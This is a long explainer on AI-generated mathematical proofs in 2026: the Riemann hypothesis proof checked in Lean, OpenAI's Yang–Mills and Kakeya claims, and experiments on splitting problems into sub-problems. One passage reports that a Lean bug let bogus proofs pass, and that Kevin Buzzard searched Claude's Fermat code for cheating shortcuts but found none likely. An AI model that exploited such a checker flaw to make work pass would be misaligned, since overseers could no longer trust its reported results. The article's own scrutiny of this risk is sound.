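This account is hard to test, because Alpöge hasn't released his prompts or said how much computing he used. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, so the company had a lot to gain from a story in which Claude did the most brilliant work. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical interpretation. The commercial interest is a reason for caution about who contributed what, but not about the proof itself, which anyone with a large enough computer can check.

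In August, a non-mathematician using a research version of Claude got a good theorem about zeros but made no progress on the hypothesis. Three months later, an expert, Alpöge, solved it with an internal version. His guidance probably mattered a great deal. But Anthropic's models may also have improved in the meantime, and he may have used far more than 31 million tokens, so we can't tell from the two attempts how much of the difference was due to him.

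### Six weeks and 17 million lines

A timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October with "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with "GRH", the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the resulting code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

The generalised hypothesis extends the same claim to the zeros of Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed among groups, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The proof covers all Dirichlet *L*-functions, but not the wider families of functions for which mathematicians expect a similar statement to hold.

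Many reports also mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, a figure from a footnote in the note. On 23 November Alpöge said it was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his explanation that he didn't want "any slop writeup attached to this problem". He also admitted that the Lean code "is full of garbage", though it compiles.

The original code was much longer than the argument required. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 300,000 lines meant for readers and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact version proves the same five theorems and is 99.6% shorter than the original. At 50 lines a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages.

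### Who checked what

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Even Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented a five-page proof in 2018 that Litt called "incorrect, or at best far from complete" in Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page manuscript, written by conventional means, that he said still had gaps.

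Alpöge's claim was different because a machine could check it. The checks followed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge | He released the Lean files, which nobody outside had yet confirmed |
| 21 November | Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative | The formal statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are both correct |
| 21 November | Rubinstein | The original code passed all four of his checks, including one with an independent kernel |
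| 22 November | Andrew Sutherland | The original code compiled and three outside checkers accepted it, with two other runs unfinished |
| 26 November | Rubinstein | Six kernels accepted the compact version |

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library, endorsed a single joint statement certifying the formal statement as well as the proof. Some news reports wrongly described this as two independent groups declaring full confidence in the proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland, at two different universities, ran their own checks and published the details, which is better evidence of independent verification.

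The joint statement confirmed on 21 November that the formal statement was the real problem, so Hindustan Times was mistaken when it wrote in late November that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming this. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two separate comparison tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's existing definition, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in July 2025. Rubinstein's page gives the five theorems in Lean and explains why they express the intended hypotheses.

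The other way the result could fail is through a fault in Lean itself. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share the same bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked from an export of the proof that couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original files. On 22 November, Sutherland still had runs to finish, including a check of the full export with Lean's standard kernel (*Гипотеза Римана*, 2026). By 26 November, that kernel had accepted the compact version in both Rubinstein's and Sutherland's runs.

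James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at the University of Oxford, put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%. That seems about right, or perhaps a little low after the second round of checks. On 1 December Root.cz reported that people had raised minor technical points but no serious error.

The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. In early December, the institute still hadn't decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, according to International Business Times. The delay is due to the prize rules and doesn't mean the institute has found a problem with the proof.

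Claude's August paper also showed that at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple, meaning they have multiplicity one. Hung Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had already reached 19/27, or about 70.4%, by assuming the hypothesis. Their result now holds without any assumption, so it surpasses Claude's.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

Brian Conrad of Stanford University told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Mathematicians normally expect an author to be able to explain every step and answer questions about it. Alpöge couldn't do this and left others to work out what the code contained.

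Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. Borrowing Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, and wasn't claiming to be its author in the usual way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. He also teaches his students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, so he and Conrad disagree mainly about whether an author has to reach that goal before publishing.

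Conrad's objection would be stronger if Alpöge had released an unreadable proof in ordinary prose, because specialists would have had to spend months looking for errors. Because the proof was written in Lean, they could confirm within a day that the theorem was true. Publishing early also let Sernau shorten the code and Rubinstein begin an explanation within a week. Alpöge could still have cleaned up the code first, and he has accepted that criticism.

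Maynard's reservation is more about the proof than its author. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he told The New York Times. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, so confirming it adds little by itself. Mathematicians had hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere. According to International Business Times, Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a correct and understood proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", completing a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics. The similarity to Stepanov's argument suggests that the code may contain such a dictionary, but people can use it only if they can read it.

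Alpöge expects that they will. He argues that the hypothesis "should be easy", that the difficulty comes from how mathematicians currently set up the subject, and that most of his argument will prove unnecessary. The compact version supports the last point for the code, but it is less clear that shorter code is easier to understand. By 1 December there were two expositions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI had written much of both and nobody independent had reviewed either in full. Tao's summer warning about "proof overload" applies here too, since AI systems can produce explanations faster than experts can read them.

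Mathematicians had debated a case like this before it happened. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, asked people to consider whether protecting the values of mathematics "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, said in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the discipline's primary goal is to expand human understanding. In reply, profbachman's *The Leiden Declaration* asked what mathematicians should do if they must choose between a proof nobody can comprehend and no proof at all. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, supposing its shortest proof runs to 10 billion lines.

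The real proof was much shorter than that, so nobody had to make the extreme choice. People now have a very large but finite amount to read, and software can confirm that each simplification still proves the theorem. This weakens the case for delaying results for the sake of understanding, provided that enough mathematicians are willing to do the reading after someone else has received the credit for solving the problem.

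On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems, an early test of whether the ideas can be reused. An independent check the next day showed that the code compiled but relied on three extra axioms, each standing in for a published theorem. As of 1 December, nobody had confirmed that the axioms match those theorems.

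## Yang–Mills theory, the Kakeya conjecture and AI results in physics

OpenAI claimed two more results on 26 October 2026, the day it announced its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both were on problems that people had already partly solved. One is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind modern particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. The other settles the Kakeya conjecture, about needles turning in space, in every dimension. Both results have Lean proofs, but physicists disagree about how much the Yang–Mills theorem establishes.

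### What Yang–Mills theory describes

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) explains the theory's starting point with clocks. If there were a clock at every point in space, moving them all forward an hour would change nothing, because only the differences between clocks matter. But if you set each clock separately, a particle travelling between two points needs a record of how the settings differ. A field can carry that record. In electromagnetism, this is the electromagnetic field, whose particles are photons.

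Two electromagnetic corrections give the same result in either order, like two turns of a clock hand. Yang and Mills allowed corrections that are more like rotations of a book. Tipping a book forwards and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different position from turning it first and then tipping it. Because the order matters, the field acts on itself. Gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, interact strongly with one another, while photons hardly affect one another.

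Yang–Mills theory at first seemed to require charged particles with no mass, which nobody had ever seen. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier and decided not to publish them for that reason. Physicists later found ways around this problem, and by the 1970s they were using Yang–Mills theories to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. Pure Yang–Mills theory contains only the force-carrying particles. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the full theory of the strong force, adds quarks.

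### What it means for the theory to exist

Physicists use approximations to calculate with Yang–Mills theory, and the results agree very well with experiments. Mathematicians also want to know that these calculations approximate a well-defined object. The usual way to construct it is to replace space and time with a finite grid of points, on which the theory is an enormous but ordinary integral. You then make the grid finer and larger without limit, and try to show that the answers approach a theory that satisfies certain axioms, including compatibility with relativity.

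Reaching a limit is not enough, because the interactions can disappear in that limit. In a 2021 paper, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that this happens to a simpler theory in four dimensions. The theory has interactions on every grid, but in the limit its particles pass straight through each other. A reader of Not Even Wrong, a blog by Peter Woit of Columbia University, raised the same worry about OpenAI's claim and knew of no standard list of tests that would rule out this problem.

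The Clay Institute's problem is to prove that Yang–Mills theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

### Balaban's programme

In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban, later of Rutgers University, developed a way to control the theory as the grid gets finer. The main idea is to zoom out in steps. Each step groups neighbouring grid points into blocks and averages the field over each block, which gives a new theory on a coarser grid. If each step doubles the spacing, ten steps increase it from about a thousandth to 1, and 30 steps increase it from about a billionth to 1.

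At each step, Balaban had to show that the averaged theory closely resembled the previous one, with a slightly different interaction strength and a small error. A finer starting grid needs more steps, so the errors have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit, but the total of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on stays below 1.65.

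Yang–Mills interactions get weaker at short distances, which helps because the field on a very fine grid behaves almost as if it had no interactions. But this approximation fails in the rare places where the field is large. Balaban had to bound the effect of those places separately at every scale, which accounts for much of the length and difficulty of his papers.

By the end of the 1980s he had shown that the theory's most basic quantity stays bounded on arbitrarily fine grids in a finite box. In their 2000 description of the problem for the Clay Institute, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten said the construction in a box was incomplete but could probably be finished by extending known methods. They knew of no way to then make the box infinitely large.

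Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but faced no obvious insurmountable obstacles, and that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. Nobody can test this directly, but the evidence supports it for a finite box. Witten and Jaffe had said much the same in 2000, before OpenAI's proof, and that proof builds on Balaban's techniques.

The remark is less convincing for infinite space. Another reader of Woit's blog wrote that Balaban gave up mainly because he didn't know how to extend his work to infinite space. Ten people with his methods might have finished the finite-box case in the 1990s and then got stuck at the same point. OpenAI's model got past that point, but according to Woit it did so by proving a weaker kind of existence than the Clay problem requires.

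The history resembles that of the Kepler conjecture, where people had a plan decades before they could carry it out. In both cases, extra labour from a machine was very valuable.

### The review by five physicists

OpenAI left the checking and release of the Yang–Mills material to a group chaired by David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the other four members as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

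| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | OpenAI's models produce a written proof that Yang–Mills theory exists |
| 18 September | They produce a proof for QCD |
| 16 October | OpenAI finishes the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the results without releasing the proofs |
| 10 November | The five physicists say they are satisfied with the pure Yang–Mills proof, and release about a million lines of Lean |
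| 25 November | They release the 1,147-page written proof and all the other material they hold |

The reviewers concentrated on whether the formal theorem matched the intended claim, because Lean could check the logic. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that OpenAI's original formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

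The theorem passed tests that outsiders wrote after seeing the proof, which is good evidence that it has real content. But the review doesn't cover the whole written argument. When the physicists approved the Lean proof, they said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147 pages, and they later released those pages with a warning that they had not assessed them.

The month of secrecy annoyed many people. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's own panel of mathematical advisers recommended that AI companies stop giving selected people first access to results, partly because of the risk of "borrowed reputation". Douglas and colleagues replied that the weak theorem showed the value of checking before release. But they accepted that a group like theirs shouldn't set the policy it applies, and said they would stop delaying releases until physicists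 had discussed it.

### Did OpenAI solve half of a Millennium problem?

Woit's most serious objection, in Not Even Wrong's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, is that OpenAI proved "weak-existence (compactness)", which Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem specifically excludes as an answer to the existence part.

A compactness argument shows that part of a sequence converges to a limit, but not that the whole sequence does. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … doesn't converge, but because it is bounded, some part of it must. Every other term gives 1, 1, 1, …, or −1, −1, −1, … if you start one place later. Similarly, you can show that some sequence of ever larger boxes leads to a theory in infinite space, but another sequence might lead to a different theory. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper accompanying the proof acknowledges that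 it doesn't show the limit is unique.

An exception to the exclusion allows compactness if other techniques show that the limit has further properties, for example that it satisfies the axioms and has a mass gap. The disagreement is therefore about whether OpenAI proved enough about its limit. Woit says OpenAI proved neither the mass gap nor anything comparable.

However, Jaffe, who wrote the exclusion with Witten, is one of the five reviewers who approved the proof, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Their support is strong evidence that the theorem is important, but it doesn't show that the theorem meets the Clay Institute's condition. OpenAI appears to have proved that at least one theory passes the reviewers' tests for Yang–Mills theory. Woit has the better case on the wording of the Clay problem, and "half of a Millennium problem" is too generous.

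OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of QCD and of a "unified completion of the Standard Model". The Standard Model is physicists' current theory of all known particles and every force except gravity. After the November release, Woit reported in Not Even Wrong's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the second construction is an SU(5) theory, an old proposal for unifying the forces, without the Higgs field that the Standard Model requires. He called OpenAI's description "simply fraudulent". He gives no evidence of intent, which a charge of fraud requires, but a theory without a Higgs field doesn't fit that description well. The reviewers' assessments of both claims were still very incomplete, so neither claim should count for much yet.

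### Alpöge and Sussman's parallel work

Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have also been working on a rigorous construction of Yang–Mills theory, and unlike OpenAI they posted their drafts as they went. In October Woit described a manuscript of roughly a thousand pages on the three-dimensional theory, which is easier than the four-dimensional one because its short-distance behaviour is milder. Alpöge and Sussman said they also had an existence proof in four dimensions, including for infinite space, but it was tens of thousands of pages long and unchecked.

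If that proof is correct, two groups completed similar constructions within a few months of each other, after nobody had done so for more than 30 years. This would support Witten's view that the programme mainly needed more work. But an unchecked manuscript of that length is very weak evidence, because some of its steps could easily be wrong.

### The Kakeya conjecture

In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked how small an area a needle can sweep while turning to point in every direction. Two years later Abram Besicovitch found that a set containing a needle in every direction can have zero area. The modern conjecture replaces the needles with thin tubes, which can slide but not rotate. It concerns how quickly the volume they fill together can shrink as the tubes get thinner, when they are arranged to overlap as much as possible.

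Mathematicians measure this with the Minkowski dimension. If a three-dimensional arrangement had dimension 2.5, making the tubes 100 times thinner would reduce the volume about tenfold. If it has dimension 3, the volume can still fall towards zero, but more slowly than any fixed power of the thickness. The Kakeya conjecture is that the dimension always equals that of the surrounding space, so it is 3 in three-dimensional space.

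Mathematicians settled the two-dimensional case in 1971. Thomas Wolff proved in 1995 that Kakeya sets in three dimensions have dimension at least 2.5, and a few years later Nets Katz, Izabella Łaba and Terence Tao raised this bound by a tiny amount. In 2022, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the case of "sticky" arrangements, in which tubes that point in nearly the same direction also lie close together. They used that result to prove the full three-dimensional conjecture in 2025. Katz called the proof "a once-in-a-century kind of result" in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025).

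OpenAI's model approached the problem through waves. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that a wave can focus sharply for a moment but can't stay focused for long. Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT, sobre a resolução* explains that the two-dimensional case was proved in 2019. OpenAI claims a proof for every dimension. According to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, the model produced the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

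Waves are connected to needles because you can split a wave into small packets, each of which travels in a straight line and traces out a tube in space and time. If tubes pointing in many directions could crowd into too small a volume, you could build a wave that stayed focused there for too long. Local smoothing rules out such a wave, so it implies the Kakeya conjecture. It also implies Elias Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem about waves.

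Mathematicians had worked out these implications long before 2026, so once the model had proved local smoothing, the Kakeya conjecture followed from existing theorems. The model could also draw on the proofs from 2019 and 2025, both of which Wang co-wrote, though it is less clear how much of its argument comes from them. Still, going from two dimensions to every dimension is a large step. In 2019 Katz and Zahl had shown only that a Kakeya set in four dimensions has dimension at least about 3.06, far short of the conjectured 4.

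OpenAI released the written and Lean proofs immediately, so specialists could start checking them without waiting for a committee. The claim is therefore closer to being confirmed than the Yang–Mills one, although its formal statement also needs independent confirmation. Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October complained that papers from AI laboratories were almost impenetrable.

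### The gluon formula

The best-known AI result in physics before the autumn was about the scattering amplitudes of gluons. Physicists use a scattering amplitude to calculate the probability that particles interact in a particular way. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how it spins relative to its direction of travel. According to a standard argument, if only one gluon has minus helicity, the simplest part of the amplitude, which leaves out quantum loops, is zero.

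In February 2026 Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, with Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI, posted a preprint showing that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, called the half-collinear limit. This alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a space-time with two time directions, so no collider could test the formula.

People calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 simplified them, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. NE Herald reports that an internal version of the model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The formula also satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones.

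This result counts as co-developed under the definitions used here because the physicists chose the question and did the first calculations. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) says Strominger had been unimpressed by ChatGPT's earlier answers and had told a former student who joined OpenAI that physics needed him more. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) called the formula "a genuinely new result", which carries some weight because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but questioned how far the method would generalise.

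The formula doesn't solve a decades-old problem, because hardly anyone had been looking for it. Physicists had assumed for decades that these amplitudes were zero.

### How many of the physics problems were old?

Most of the other AI results in physics concerned questions that were recent or already answered. In 2025, the collection *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* described how GPT-5 rediscovered symmetries that Lupsasca had found only months before in an equation for waves around a black hole. It did so after he gave it an easier version of the problem as a warm-up.

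Astra's August 2026 theorem on repeated quantum games answered a question that people had worked on for at least a decade. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen calls the question one of his favourite problems but doesn't think it is "anywhere close to the most important problems" in quantum information theory.

In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) used Lean to check part of Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten's 1994 solution of a simpler theory related to QCD. The physics was already known, and Douglas aimed to find a better way to audit AI-generated derivations. He writes out each physical assumption as a named postulate and has Lean check everything that follows from them, so readers can judge a short list of assumptions instead of a long argument.

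Of these physics results, only the Yang–Mills proof clearly concerns a problem that people had seriously tried and failed to solve for decades. The Navier–Stokes result is a second if you count it as physics. Both problems had precise mathematical statements, and people had already developed much of the method for each.

Vishnu Jejjala of the University of the Witwatersrand told Head Topics that AI could handle Yang–Mills because the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line. Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, has none of these advantages. Physicists would first have to choose the right principles, and they have few measurements to guide them.

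Checking is also harder without an agreed theorem to prove. In November a reader asked Woit about a new AI-written paper on quantum gravity and said that it seemed clear and well explained. Woit replied that he had seen thousands of similar claims fail and saw no reason to spend time on this one. He argued that in mathematics a Lean proof of something new and important at least guarantees that the paper contains something worthwhile, and that physics has no equivalent. His dismissal isn't evidence that the paper is wrong, and a correct paper could go unread for a long time until physicists have an easy way to test such work.

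## What breaking a problem into sub-problems changes

Tadeusz Balaban's plan for Yang–Mills theory gave OpenAI's model a list of smaller tasks to finish. Many hard problems have been solved after someone divided them into smaller questions, called sub-problems, that people or machines then answered. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found large gains from splitting a problem into parts, but they are much weaker evidence that AI systems can find a good way to split a problem that has resisted people for decades.

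### Fermat and Poincaré

Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Direct attempts to prove it went badly. Anthropic recounts that people produced 621 wrong proofs in the first year after a German prize of 100,000 marks was offered in 1908.

The successful route went through elliptic curves. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey pointed out that a solution *a^p* + *b^p* = *c^p*, with *p* a prime, would give a very strange one:

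*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a^p*)(*x* + *b^p*)

Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured in the 1950s that every elliptic curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a certain highly symmetric function. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Frey's curve can't be modular. His theorem completed a reduction, a proof that solving one problem is enough to solve another. Proving that all curves of Frey's general type are modular would now also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

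Almost all mathematicians thought the modularity conjecture was out of reach, but Andrew Wiles started work on it that year and split it further. A known theorem matched many of the curves to a modular form "modulo 3", which means looking only at remainders after dividing by 3. Wiles needed a lifting step to turn this partial match into a complete one, and a way to switch to the prime 5 when 3 didn't work. In 1993 a reviewer's question exposed a gap in the lifting step. The rest of the proof was still valid, and in September 1994 Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the gap using an approach Wiles had discarded earlier.

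The Poincaré conjecture says that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere, up to stretching, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Richard Hamilton planned to prove this by smoothing out the space with Ricci flow, which evens out curvature much as heat evens out in a metal bar. In 1982 he showed that this works for spaces with a certain kind of positive curvature. In other spaces, the flow can pinch part of the space into a thin neck and then break down. Hamilton proposed cutting out each neck just before that happens, capping the ends and continuing. But he couldn't rule out one troublesome kind of breakdown, and he still needed to show that the process wouldn't require endless cuts. Grigori Perelman solved both problems two decades after Hamilton's first paper on the flow.

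Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture were open for much longer before there was a plan for breaking them into parts than after. Fermat's Last Theorem was open for about 349 years before Ribet's theorem and eight years after it, and the Poincaré conjecture for 78 years before Ricci flow and about 21 after. This doesn't show that finding the parts was harder than solving them, because few people spent those early years looking for a plan of this kind, and much of the necessary mathematics didn't exist yet. Once the plans were public, the remaining parts still took some of the best mathematicians years to solve.

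### A simple probability model

Suppose a plan has *n* parts and an AI system solves each with chance *p* per try. With one try at each, it solves all of them with chance *p^n*. Now suppose a reliable checker rejects every wrong answer, and the system can try each part up to *k* times. It fails at a part only if all *k* tries fail, which has chance (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of solving all *n* parts is then

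(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*.

With 20 parts and a 30% chance per try, retries make an enormous difference:

| Tries allowed per part | Chance of solving one part | Chance of solving all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | About 3 in 100 billion |
| 5 | 83% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 56% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 98% |

The gain depends on checking each part separately. If the checker could only accept or reject the whole argument, the system would have to start again after every failure and would need about 29 billion complete attempts on average. With a separate check on each part, it needs about 3.3 tries per part, or 67 in total.

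Different workers can also try the parts at the same time. If each try takes an hour, one worker needs about 67 hours on average to finish all twenty parts. Twenty workers with one part each need about 11 hours, which is how long the unluckiest of them takes on average.

### Limits of the model

The calculation assumes that the plan is sound, meaning that solving every part solves the problem. If only 5% of plans are sound, the 98% chance falls to about 5%. Trying fifty independent plans would raise it back to 92%. But plans from the same system are unlikely to be independent, and 5% may be far too optimistic. Claude's first 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis all failed. If each had independently had even a 0.5% chance of working, all 650 would fail only about 4% of the time. Anthropic published a list of approaches to the hypothesis, with several labeled "no-go".

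Retries also help only if failures are partly due to chance. If a system can always solve 30% of the parts and can never solve the other 70%, its average success rate is still 30%, but retrying doesn't help, and the chance that it can solve all 20 parts is still about 3 in 100 billion. Epoch AI's trial on Erdős problems looked more like this than like repeated coin tosses, since GPT-6 Astra solved a few conjectures repeatedly and never solved most of the others.

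Without a checker, a longer argument is more likely to contain an error. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 20-part argument has an 82% chance of being entirely right and a 100-part argument has a 37% chance. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in August 2026 uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each were 99.99% likely to be right, the chance of no errors would be about 5%. Mathematicians can often repair an error, as Wiles did, so the chance that the main theorem is true would be higher. But a proof this long needs every step checked, and only software can do that in a reasonable time.

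The software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let it accept a short, bogus proof of the theorem. Because of this bug, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, searched Claude's code for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, about 100 lines were neither definitions nor proofs, and they set up a convenient shortcut. Buzzard thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had used a trick to complete the proof.

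### Experiments with and without splitting

The clearest evidence on splitting problems comes from theorem provers that researchers ran with and without it. *Hilbert* (2025) describes a system that first has a specialised model attempt a complete Lean proof. If that fails, a general language model outlines a proof, and the system treats each gap as a new theorem, splitting it again if necessary. The specialised model alone solved 75% of a standard set of competition problems, with four tries at each. Splitting raised the success rate substantially, and most of the gain came from the first few levels of sub-problems.

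Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *ProofEvolve*, separated the effects of splitting and retrying. They gave different versions of their system the same language model and budget on 60 competition-level problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 32 |
| Without splitting into subgoals | 11 |
| Without repairing rejected steps | 9 |

Splitting problems roughly tripled the number solved, and so did the ability to correct a step after Lean rejected it. The probability model predicts that the two should depend on each other. A split proof still fails if any part fails and can't be retried, while retrying without splitting means getting the whole proof right in a single try.

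The system also uses unfinished proofs to decide what to do next. If a plan has four parts and Lean has accepted three, the attempt scores 0.75. The system then works on whichever open part would raise the score most. It keeps the parts it has proved, even from failed attempts, to use on other problems. In a separate test with another model, a library of 5,546 of these proofs raised the success rate on 744 new theorems by about four percentage points. Picking proofs from the library at random gave no improvement, so the benefit came from finding relevant ones.

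Other recent provers try to reject bad plans early. *MechMath* (2026) describes checking each subgoal for obvious counterexamples and missing assumptions before trying to prove it. The system in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a language model to judge the plan, including whether any one step looks disproportionately hard. Even so, a single hard subgoal can end the search, as in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), where the procedure stops if a required subgoal is still unproved when its budget of attempts runs out.

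These experiments are good evidence that splitting a problem into parts helps when the problem has a known, fairly short solution. Competition organizers designed each problem to be solvable in a few hours, so a sound plan with manageable parts certainly exists, but an open problem may not have one.

### Working from a blueprint

Projects to formalize a known proof are a larger test of whether AI can solve the parts once people have supplied the plan. They often start from a blueprint, a document that divides the proof into small statements and records how they depend on each other. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes instructions for an agent dedicated to writing and maintaining one. In *LeanMarathon*, the blueprint is also the agents' task list and only shared memory.

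For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof. Its early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, an open platform for dividing up this kind of work.

In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) store each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent needs only the statement to use a theorem, so it can work on a later step before anyone has proved the earlier ones. They explain that it isn't enough to put a large unfinished proof in shared files and ask many agents to fill in the gaps, because a change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents editing the same files get in each other's way.

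This creates a risk of circular arguments, in which one theorem relies on a second and the second relies on the first. Prove2Me checks theorems one at a time, so Anthropic also needed to check the whole proof for circular arguments after the run.

The 11-day run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web estimates the cost at $300,000, based on the public price of a model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable. Buzzard had a grant of £1 million over five years for his own project. In April 2026, he was still presenting automatic formalization as something that might help later (*What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard, 2026).

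Anthropic introduced a new system for running the agents along with the platform, and the failed attempts had produced about 7% of the final proof, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that the platform was the only difference between failure and success. The work was not a controlled experiment, but the early attempts reportedly failed because agents lost track of what remained to be done, which a shared map of the proof should fix.

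The day-by-day account in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows how badly the agents judged the difficulty of the parts. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. One step estimated at "weeks" took two hours and 16 minutes, mainly because Claude had already written most of the hard mathematics for something else. Another lemma, estimated at a few days, turned out to need Ribet's theorem, which was itself estimated at months. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they may not be typical.

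Some of the smaller statements were false. Agents usually reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several mistakes early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. Lean should never accept a proof of a false statement, so such mistakes mainly waste work.

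People have to be much more careful with the main statement than with the intermediate ones. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of formally proved statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics. On Prove2Me, people check the final goal, its definitions and a few milestones. Agents can invent all the other statements, because an odd intermediate lemma does no harm if it helps prove the right theorem.

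Smaller projects can work the same way. Anthropic reports that its researchers took three days, using three personal Claude subscriptions, to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Agents in one of Terence Tao's projects now complete tasks that he had expected would wait weeks for a volunteer, according to *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026).

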